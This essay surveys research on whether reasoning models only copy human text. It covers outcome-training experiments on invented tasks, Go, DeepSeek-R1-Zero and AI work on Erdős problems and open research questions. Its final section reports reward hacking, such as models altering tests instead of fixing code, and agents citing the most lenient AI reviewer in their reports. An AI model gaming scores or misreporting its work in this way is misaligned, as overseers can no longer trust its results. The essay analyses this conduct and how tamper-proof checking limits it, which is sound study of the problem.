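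The pretraining text consists of chains of 5 to 50 such steps. A program starts from a random word, picks any step the rules allow, writes down the result and continues from there. The network learned to predict this text with the usual loss, so it learned by copying. But no person wrote the text, and the chains have no goal, so none of them demonstrates how to solve a problem.

For outcome training, the researchers took a single letter and expanded it repeatedly, for example from a to qs, then nds, then ndiq. The network had to shrink the long word back to the original letter, writing out every step:

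ndiq → qiq → qs → a

The model earned a reward of 1 if it used the right format, started each step where the last one ended and finished on the right letter, and 0 otherwise. The reward didn't depend on whether the steps obeyed the grammar, so an illegal jump to the right letter would also have earned a 1.

Answers were limited to 256 tokens. The researchers tested the network on 80 new problems that were too long to solve within this limit by applying one rule at a time, so the network had to combine rules. It could apply two in sequence as a single step (qiq → a, which skips qs), or apply two in different places at once (ndiq → qs). The pretraining text contained neither kind of step. A checker used the grammar to label each step the network wrote as a single rule, a valid combination or an invalid step.

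With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 14 of the 80, or 17.5%. The problems were in five groups of 16, ordered by length. The base model solved 10 in the easiest group, 3 in the second, 1 in the third, and none in the two hardest. Abdulsalam and colleagues describe the hard problems as "reliably accessible" within 16 attempts after outcome training, though they plot the trained model's scores on a graph and don't state a percentage.

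On the two hardest groups, the base model failed all 32,768 attempts, so its average chance of success per attempt was probably below 0.01%. Even at 0.01%, it would solve only about one such problem in 600 if it had 16 attempts at each. The base models that Yue and colleagues tested caught up with their trained versions after tens or hundreds of attempts, but this one did not come close.

But much of the difficulty comes from the limit on length. If the limit had been twice as long, the base model might have solved many of these problems one rule at a time. The trained network had learned a shorter way to do something the base model could already partly do, like a student who learns to do two lines of algebra in one.

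The combined steps appeared late. Early in outcome training, the network succeeded mostly with single-rule steps, which it got better at chaining. Sequential combinations began to spread after about 5,000 rounds and outnumbered single-rule steps by about round 12,500. Combinations in different places came later still. By the end, most of the sequential combinations the network wrote were ones it had used earlier in training. Most of the training runs on ordinary models lasted a few hundred steps. A tiny network's rounds aren't equivalent to a large model's, but these results are a reason not to conclude too much from short runs.

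Premise 1 of the objection from origins, that a model produces steps of reasoning because similar steps occur in human text, is false of this network. It never saw human text, and its combined steps don't occur in the text it did see. A defender can correctly reply that it built each combination from single steps it had copied, but people also build long proofs from short inferences they learned from others. The limit reading is unaffected, because the network went beyond its text through reward rather than copying.

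### What pretraining had to supply

Whether outcome training produced these combined steps depended on the pretraining text. The program that generated this text could expand or shrink the current word, and the researchers varied how strongly it favoured shrinking. For example, if the rules allow three expansions and one shrinking step, a program with no preference shrinks the word a quarter of the time. If a shrinking step counts four times as much as an expansion, the program shrinks the word 4/7 of the time, or 57%. Networks pretrained with little or no preference for shrinking never reliably developed combined steps, and those pretrained with a stronger preference developed them earlier and used them more.

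A stronger preference for shrinking makes shrinking steps both more common and more likely to follow one another. To separate these effects, Abdulsalam and colleagues generated a text with about as many shrinking steps as one of the successful texts, but fewer in a row. A network pretrained on it did about as badly as one pretrained on text with no preference for shrinking. So the network needed to have seen several shrinking steps in a row, not just to have seen the rules often, even though none of those sequences was aimed at a target.

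This is consistent with part of the elicitation view. Outcome training created strategies that weren't in the training text, but only from habits that pretraining had begun to form.

### Learning from failures as well as successes

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a second copy of the pretrained network on the same problems with the same reward, but used rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy its own successful attempts. This copy improved faster at first and then levelled off. Outcome training overtook it, and the gap was widest on the hardest problems.

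The copy that had rejection fine-tuning wrote many steps that weren't in the pretraining text, so a lack of new steps doesn't explain why it fell behind. A large share of those steps were invalid. The outcome-trained network wrote far fewer invalid steps, and a growing share of its new steps were valid combinations.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and 4 succeed. It uses an invalid shortcut and a valid one, as follows:

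| | In the 4 successes | In the 12 failures | Share of successes minus share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid shortcut | 2 | 9 | 2/4 − 9/12 = −0.25 |
| Valid shortcut | 3 | 1 | 3/4 − 1/12 = +0.67 |

Rejection fine-tuning discards the 12 failures and trains the model to reproduce the 4 successes word for word. Half of these successes contain the invalid shortcut, so the model is trained on the shortcut as well as on valid reasoning.

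The outcome training in this experiment instead gives each attempt the score that Cai and colleagues start from, which compares its reward with the average for the problem. Here each success scores about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The attempts that contain the invalid shortcut have a total score of about −1.7, so training discourages it. Those that contain the valid shortcut have a total of about 4.6, so training encourages it. In general, for any feature of an attempt:

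total score = √(n(G − n)) × (k₊/n − k₋/(G − n))

G is the number of attempts, n is the number that succeed, and k₊ and k₋ are the numbers of successes and failures that have the feature. The square root is positive, so the sign of the difference in the brackets (the last column of the table) determines whether training encourages or discourages the feature.

The example slightly exaggerates the contrast, because copying the successes would also reduce the use of the invalid shortcut, which appears in 11 of the 16 attempts (69%) but in only half of the successes. Abdulsalam and colleagues prove that the two methods push a model in the same direction if it makes unlimited attempts and the adjustments are tiny, which would explain why rejection fine-tuning started so well. The methods differ when a model trains repeatedly on small batches. On this batch, copying would reduce the use of the invalid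 shortcut to 50% and then stop, whereas comparing successes with failures would keep reducing it.

### The same test on a model that has read human text

Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried the idea on Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model. The task was to simplify logic circuits, which are networks of gates such as "and" and "or" that combine true and false values. They replaced the names of the gates with meaningless symbols, then trained the model on worked examples that showed what each gate does and how to remove one gate at a time. Next they used outcome training with a limit of 128 tokens, which was too short to solve the harder circuits one gate at a time.

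The model developed shortcuts that removed several gates in one step. The table shows how often it used four of them correctly on new circuits. None of the worked examples showed any of the four. "Xor" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so "Y xor Y" is always false.

| Shortcut | Needed during outcome training? | Used correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X xor (Y xor Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 circuits |
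| X and (Y xor not-Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y xor Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

In the first three shortcuts, part of the circuit always has the same value and can be dropped. The model applied this idea to a case its training hadn't required. The last shortcut needs a different idea, and the model never found it. When the researchers checked its correct answers, every step was valid.

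However, Qwen3-4B's training data presumably included a good deal about logic. Once the model had worked out what a symbol did, it could have identified the symbol as "xor" and applied a rule it had already learned. So this test shows that something similar happens in a real language model, but it can't show that the strategies were missing from the model's training.

### Combining skills the model already has

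Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, ran a different kind of controlled test. They started with an ordinary model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and taught it 25 invented functions that change a string of letters and have uninformative names such as func_15 and func_16. func_15 puts each letter in brackets, and func_16 removes a letter that repeats the one before it. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b», but the opposite order gives «a»«a»«b», because the brackets separate the two a's.

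The model first learned each function alone, from its own correct attempts. It then received outcome training on problems that applied two functions in turn, without seeing their definitions again. The researchers tested it on functions left out of the outcome training.

The trained model solved 64% of two-function problems, about 30% of three-function problems and 15% of four-function problems, although its training problems never had more than two functions. Rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems led to 15% accuracy on two functions and at most 2.6% on three. Outcome training on single functions raised accuracy on those to about 90%, but accuracy on problems with three or more stayed near zero.

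Here too, the untrained model didn't catch up when given more attempts. On five-function problems, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. On one- and two-function problems the lead shrank, as Yue and colleagues had found on ordinary tests. Yuan and colleagues argue that the earlier result came from testing models on problems they could mostly solve already.

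The model's mistakes also changed. Before this training, it ignored one of the functions in more than half of its answers to three-function problems. Afterwards it never did, and its most common mistake was applying a function incorrectly.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew the basic arithmetic of Countdown solved 17% of the three-number puzzles before outcome training on the string functions alone, and 35% after it. A model without the basic Countdown skills did not improve with the same training.

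### Is it enough to practise the parts?

Most studies find, as Yuan and colleagues did, that outcome training on separate skills doesn't teach a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after such training, models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills but almost always failed when a problem required combining two of them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same with operations on lists and other data structures. Training on single insertions and deletions did little for problems that required a sequence of them. Training on sequences improved accuracy on both single operations and sequences, though accuracy still fell as the problems got longer.

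Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, found that practising single operations is sometimes enough for a model to solve expressions that combine them. They invented four kinds of algebra, one of which adds triples of letters and starts again at A after Z. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on expressions with two to five operations. Before training, a model had failed some of these expressions in all 128 of its attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of those expressions at least one time in eight, and they solved that 22.6% about 60% of the time on average.

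Wang and colleagues explain this by noting that probabilities multiply along a chain of steps, so a gain on each step can let a model solve a problem it previously had almost no chance of solving. Their result probably differs from that of Yuan and colleagues because the models were making different kinds of errors. Better accuracy on each function can help a model that already chains the steps but makes mistakes in them, though not one that ignores a function entirely. The training also made some of the models worse at operations they had been good at.

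Training on short combinations usually helps with longer ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part ones from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that outcome training on Countdown carried over to larger sets of numbers and to forms of solution the model hadn't seen, but the model remained unreliable on some lopsided forms.

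It is less clear that outcome training can start the habit of combining skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that outcome training extended two-part solutions to three to five parts, but only when the worked examples the model had first learned to copy included some two-part problems. Without them, outcome training gave no improvement, although the model had every separate skill. The paper notes that this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues, who used no such examples. But Yuan's model had read a lot of human text, probably including plenty of computer code that applies one function to the result of another. Abdulsalam and colleagues make a similar criticism, which fits their finding that the rules alone weren't enough.

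### How much pretraining has to cover

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, measured this dependence directly by training networks with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of program-generated, school-style word problems. They counted an answer as right only if every step was right too.

The pretraining problems took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On new problems in that range, outcome training improved the score on a single attempt but not the score over 128 attempts, which is the pattern Yue and colleagues reported. On problems with 11 to 20 operations, it also improved the score over 128 attempts, as long as the practice problems were only a little harder than the pretraining problems (11 to 14 operations). Both sides of the dispute over elicitation could therefore be right about the problems they tested.

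In another experiment, the pretraining text had long problems in one setting, such as a zoo, and only very short ones, if any, in another, such as a school. Outcome training did not extend the model's skill at long problems to the second setting when that setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining text or none of it. It did when the setting made up 1%, even for problems with 20 operations.

Zhang and colleagues also compared rewarding the model for its final answer with giving it credit for valid steps. On the longest problems, giving credit for steps raised accuracy on a single attempt from 5.6% to about 10%. Rewarding only the answer works, but the model learns less from the same amount of practice when the reasoning is long.

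### Go with and without human games

The board game Go is the best-known case of a skill that machines have learned both with and without human examples. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Its developers had first trained a network to predict the moves of strong amateurs, using about 30 million positions from online games, and then improved it by having it play against versions of itself.

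DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), learned without any human games. It started with the rules and random moves and trained only by playing itself. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol.

The developers also trained a network of the same design only to predict human moves. It became better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting them, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day. This fits Sutton's view that a learner gains more from experience than from examples.

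Starting from human games didn't make AlphaGo's later play a copy of them either. In its second game against Lee Sedol, it played a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times, according to its developers. It played the move because its calculations favoured it. Anyone who thinks AlphaGo was only mimicking Go players, and AlphaGo Zero wasn't, has to explain why the human games still mattered once AlphaGo was being trained to win.

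However, Go is unusually easy to learn from scratch. When two players move at random, one of them still wins, so every game provides something to learn from, whereas random words almost never solve a mathematics problem.

### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero left out

The name of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, recalls AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero used no human examples at all, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped only supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. DeepSeek applied outcome training directly to a base model already trained on human text, rewarding correct answers and use of the required format.

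The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from about 16% to more than 70%. Its reasoning traces grew longer during training, although nobody had shown it long traces to copy. The traces also mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek put some worked examples back into the training of its main model, DeepSeek-R1.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is good evidence that a model can learn to reason at length without a set of example solutions. But its base model had trained on trillions of words, which would have included a great deal of worked mathematics, so it isn't evidence that a model can do so without human text. The experiments on invented tasks suggest that pretraining matters, because outcome training built on what the models had already learned and did little where they had learned nothing relevant.

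The systems described here that learned without human text each do one thing, such as rewriting letters or playing Go. Those that can answer questions on many subjects all started from human text, partly because English is a human convention and a system that had never seen any couldn't understand a question in it. Researchers could try to separate the language from the reasoning by removing every argument and worked solution from the pretraining text and then applying outcome training. Removing them all would be hard, because people reason in ordinary prose all the time, and in the word-problem experiment 1% was enough.

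## Results on problems that nobody had solved

Researchers who train a small network on an invented grammar know exactly what it has seen, but nobody outside the leading companies can inspect what their models have read. Open problems can rule out one kind of copying without access to the training data, because a model can't have copied a whole solution that no one had ever written down. It may still have copied its methods, since a famous open problem usually has a large literature of techniques and partial results.

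### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and AI companies announced solutions to several of them in 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) draw on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao to explain why such announcements are weak evidence. Companies announce their successes but not their failures. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made, what these cost, or how much mathematicians guided the model. It can also be unclear how much of a solution had already been published.

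Adamczewski, who works at the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, set up a test with fixed conditions. Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems that were still open in August 2026. He looked for the hardest and most interesting ones, and included only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, limited to 72 hours and $300 of computing. The models had mathematical software and 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but no internet access and no human guidance. They had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

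GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets or a different set-up, which brought its total to five. In the table, a graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and colouring it means giving joined points different colours.

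| Problem | What Erdős asked | Astra's answer | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If every selection from n whole numbers has a different sum, must the largest number be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | However slowly f(n) grows, can a graph need infinitely many colours if deleting f(n) lines makes any n of its points two-colourable? | No | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Take n whole numbers and add them in pairs. Must the number of primes that divide these sums outgrow log n? | Yes | 4 of 4 |
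| 548 | Does every graph with more than a certain number of lines contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | For every fraction α from 1 up to 2, is there a two-colourable pattern such that a graph on n points can have about n^α lines, and no more, without containing it? | Yes | 1 of 3 |

Only problems 74 and 126 count towards the score. Astra also disproved problem 1 in the main run, but at a cost of $405. Epoch spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, and 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems produced nothing. The success rate is low but known, and luck can't explain the successes as it can some pass@k scores, because a blind guess is practically never a valid proof.

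The score may also understate what the models can do, because translating a proof into Lean can be harder than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier solution by an OpenAI model that took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

### What Astra's solutions look like

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. One such set is {1, 2, 4, 8}, and another is {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that with n numbers the largest can't fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. For {3, 5, 6, 7} the fraction is 7/16, or about 0.44, and the best construction before Astra's had brought it down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like.

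A system that wrote whatever mathematicians were most likely to write would have agreed with Erdős here. It would also have agreed with him on problem 74, since he and his co-authors suspected that graphs of the kind they described existed. Astra disproved both conjectures, which it could do only by finding arguments that passed the check.

Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, shows what was and wasn't new. A tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. Suppose a graph has n points and m lines and doesn't contain some tree with k points. List the points in every possible order, and each time count the lines that join the first point to the others. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! of the orderings, and each line has two ends, so the total is 2m(n − 1)!. An inductive argument, which is the heart of Astra's proof, shows that without the tree the total can't exceed (k − 2)n!. Therefore:

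2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, so m ≤ (k − 2)n/2

Any graph with more lines than that must contain the tree, which is the conjecture. Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant. It uses induction and counts the same thing in two ways, techniques that every mathematics student learns and that Astra surely encountered in human text. But people had worked on the conjecture for more than sixty years and proved many special cases without finding this argument.

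Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everybody had missed. They think experts will need time to judge how much in these proofs is new. But if combining known techniques in a new way were copying, most published mathematics would be copying.

Repeated attempts at the same problem provide another kind of evidence. On a first, superficial look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126. The proofs of problem 126 also differed in strength, showing variously that with n numbers the count of primes grows at least as fast as n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2). A model reciting one half-remembered proof would be unlikely to vary like this. The two disproofs of problem 1, however,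 were essentially the same.

These results are strong evidence against the suspicion that a model like Astra can only look answers up. They don't show which stage of training gave Astra the ability to solve these problems, because researchers outside OpenAI can't test its base model for comparison. They also don't refute the limit reading, because that reading is about systems that learn only by copying, and OpenAI also trains its models by reinforcement learning.

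Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October 2026 people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, many through a single OpenAI release. All the solutions appeared after the published training cut-offs of the models Epoch had tested. Bloom had chosen the list before OpenAI's release, so OpenAI can't have picked these problems to make its model look good.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

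On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, sorted into 372 families of related results, by a model it hadn't released or named. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. These include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is a central question in the theory of computation, and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis.

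About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, which a computer can check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest need human readers, who soon found mistakes. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* cites a count by Retraction Watch, which found that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after release because of a sign error, and revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. Those 17 are 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but the true share with errors is probably higher, because most of the collection had hardly been read by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

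Opinions of the writing differ just as much. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the manuscripts as AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the manuscripts' publication began a new era in mathematics.

A proof in Lean doesn't guarantee that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. In September, OpenAI said that the same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean proof probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, nobody has formally checked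 the argument in the paper. A model's reasoning trace can likewise fail to correspond to its answer.

At the end of October OpenAI announced three more results, one of which concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics that underlies particle physics. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof of that result while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until other people can read the proof, it is evidence only that OpenAI is confident.

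### Whose ideas were they?

Even a correct proof may borrow its main idea. In August, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems and said that nobody had made progress on the main questions for at least a decade. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. Two mathematicians working on Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

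These complaints are partly about giving credit. A mathematician who settled an old question by combining two recent papers would get credit for the result and criticism for the missing references. But the complaints also weaken the inference that, because nobody had solved a problem, the model worked it out itself. If the decisive idea appeared in a paper last year, the model may have had little left to work out, and an outsider can't easily tell how much. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the October papers he looked at cite other authors better than before, and OpenAI promises further improvement in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

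Biology has produced a similar dispute. *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (Reuters, 2026) reported the company's announcement in September. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026) then reported that a research group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and says it had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the model could have gotten the relevant knowledge from its users, which checking the date of its training data wouldn't reveal. How much credit Claude loses depends on what the group shared. If it shared only raw measurements, the discovery still had to be made, but a worked-out hypothesis would have left little to discover. Epoch's test avoids this problem because the models it tested worked alone and offline.

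It is also hard to measure how much people helped with the results in OpenAI's October release. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one AI agent answering one prompt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, but the company didn't publish the prompts. Sutherland advises people to "treat any claims about one-shotting problems with a single agent as unverified" until others can use the model. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists exceptions to the standard procedure, including the work related to the Riemann hypothesis, which people edited to make it more readable.

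Several mathematicians suspected that no one at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, because they were so specialised or ran against expert opinion, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't reply when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, this matters more for the question of agency than another solved problem would, since a prompt normally supplies the goal, and a model that picks its own problems supplies part of it. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test doesn't measure how well a model chooses problems, and quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it.

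### Research that no program can check

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested models on work where choosing well is most of the task. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other asked for a way to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got one question, six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's write-up as they would a conference submission.

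The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The researchers nevertheless rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

One of the agents' papers got its highest mark for originality, 3 out of 4, and the other got 2, which tied for its highest. The agents' early hypotheses were also close to those the authors had started with, although the agents couldn't see the authors' papers. The agents went wrong after that. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The one working on tables tried a few signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no signal of that type would work, which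 one of the authors called "proof by example".

The agents also had their drafts reviewed by other AI systems, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents' own reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats but didn't go back to question the design, like a student who writes "the sample is too small" in the discussion section and keeps the small sample. By Sellars's standard, the agents had the right words but only part of the ability, because the criticism hardly changed what they did next.

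The objection from origins can explain this result, since published papers are full of caveats and contain few records of people abandoning a bad idea. The limits of outcome training can also explain it, since nobody has a program that can tell whether a research design is worth pursuing. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable judge of research quality could lead to quick progress through reinforcement learning. They can't say whether the AI reviewers are such a judge, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

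This does not show that models can do mathematics but not research. The study covered only two papers, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written them. The models also differ. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results, but that model had solved none of the 68 conjectures either. Nobody has published the same test on Astra.

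### When the model pursues the score

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend, for example by altering the tests a program must pass instead of fixing the program. It is now common enough to interfere with measuring what models can do. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by the time skilled people need. Its June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol depend heavily on whether METR counts the attempts in which the model cheated.

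Exploiting flaws in scoring programs counts against the claim that models only copy. A model could have picked up the general idea of cheating from text, since people have written a great deal about it. But an exploit has to fit the particular scoring program the model faces, and the natural explanation is that the model writes it because of the score it leads to. On Butlin's account, agency requires this kind of sensitivity to consequences, and learning must have produced it. Finding a flaw in a scoring program can also take a good deal of reasoning.

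A sceptic can draw a different argument from the same conduct. In these cases the model pursues the score, which is only a stand-in for the solution. Outcome training has this weakness because it rewards any right answer, including one reached by false steps. A model that cheats may be reasoning well about the test and not at all about the problem, so its high score is no evidence that it can solve the problem. The sceptic could accept that the model is an agent and still doubt that it did the mathematics.

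This doubt matters to the extent that an agent can score well without solving the problem. Kirgis and colleagues searched the agents' code and logs and found no significant reward hacking. The agents tended to give up attractive claims that experiments contradicted. But they gave too much weight to the most lenient of their AI reviewers and cited its approval in their final reports.

Epoch's test leaves very little room for error. The program that checks the proofs runs on a separate system that the model can't alter. It rejects a submission that proves a slightly different statement, changes a definition or assumes what it's supposed to prove. The remaining risk is that a formal statement doesn't match the original conjecture, so that a valid proof settles the wrong question. AI wrote 18 of the 68 formal statements, and Bloom reviewed each of them. However, Bloom has since described, in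 ordinary mathematical terms, the solutions to all five conjectures that Astra settled.
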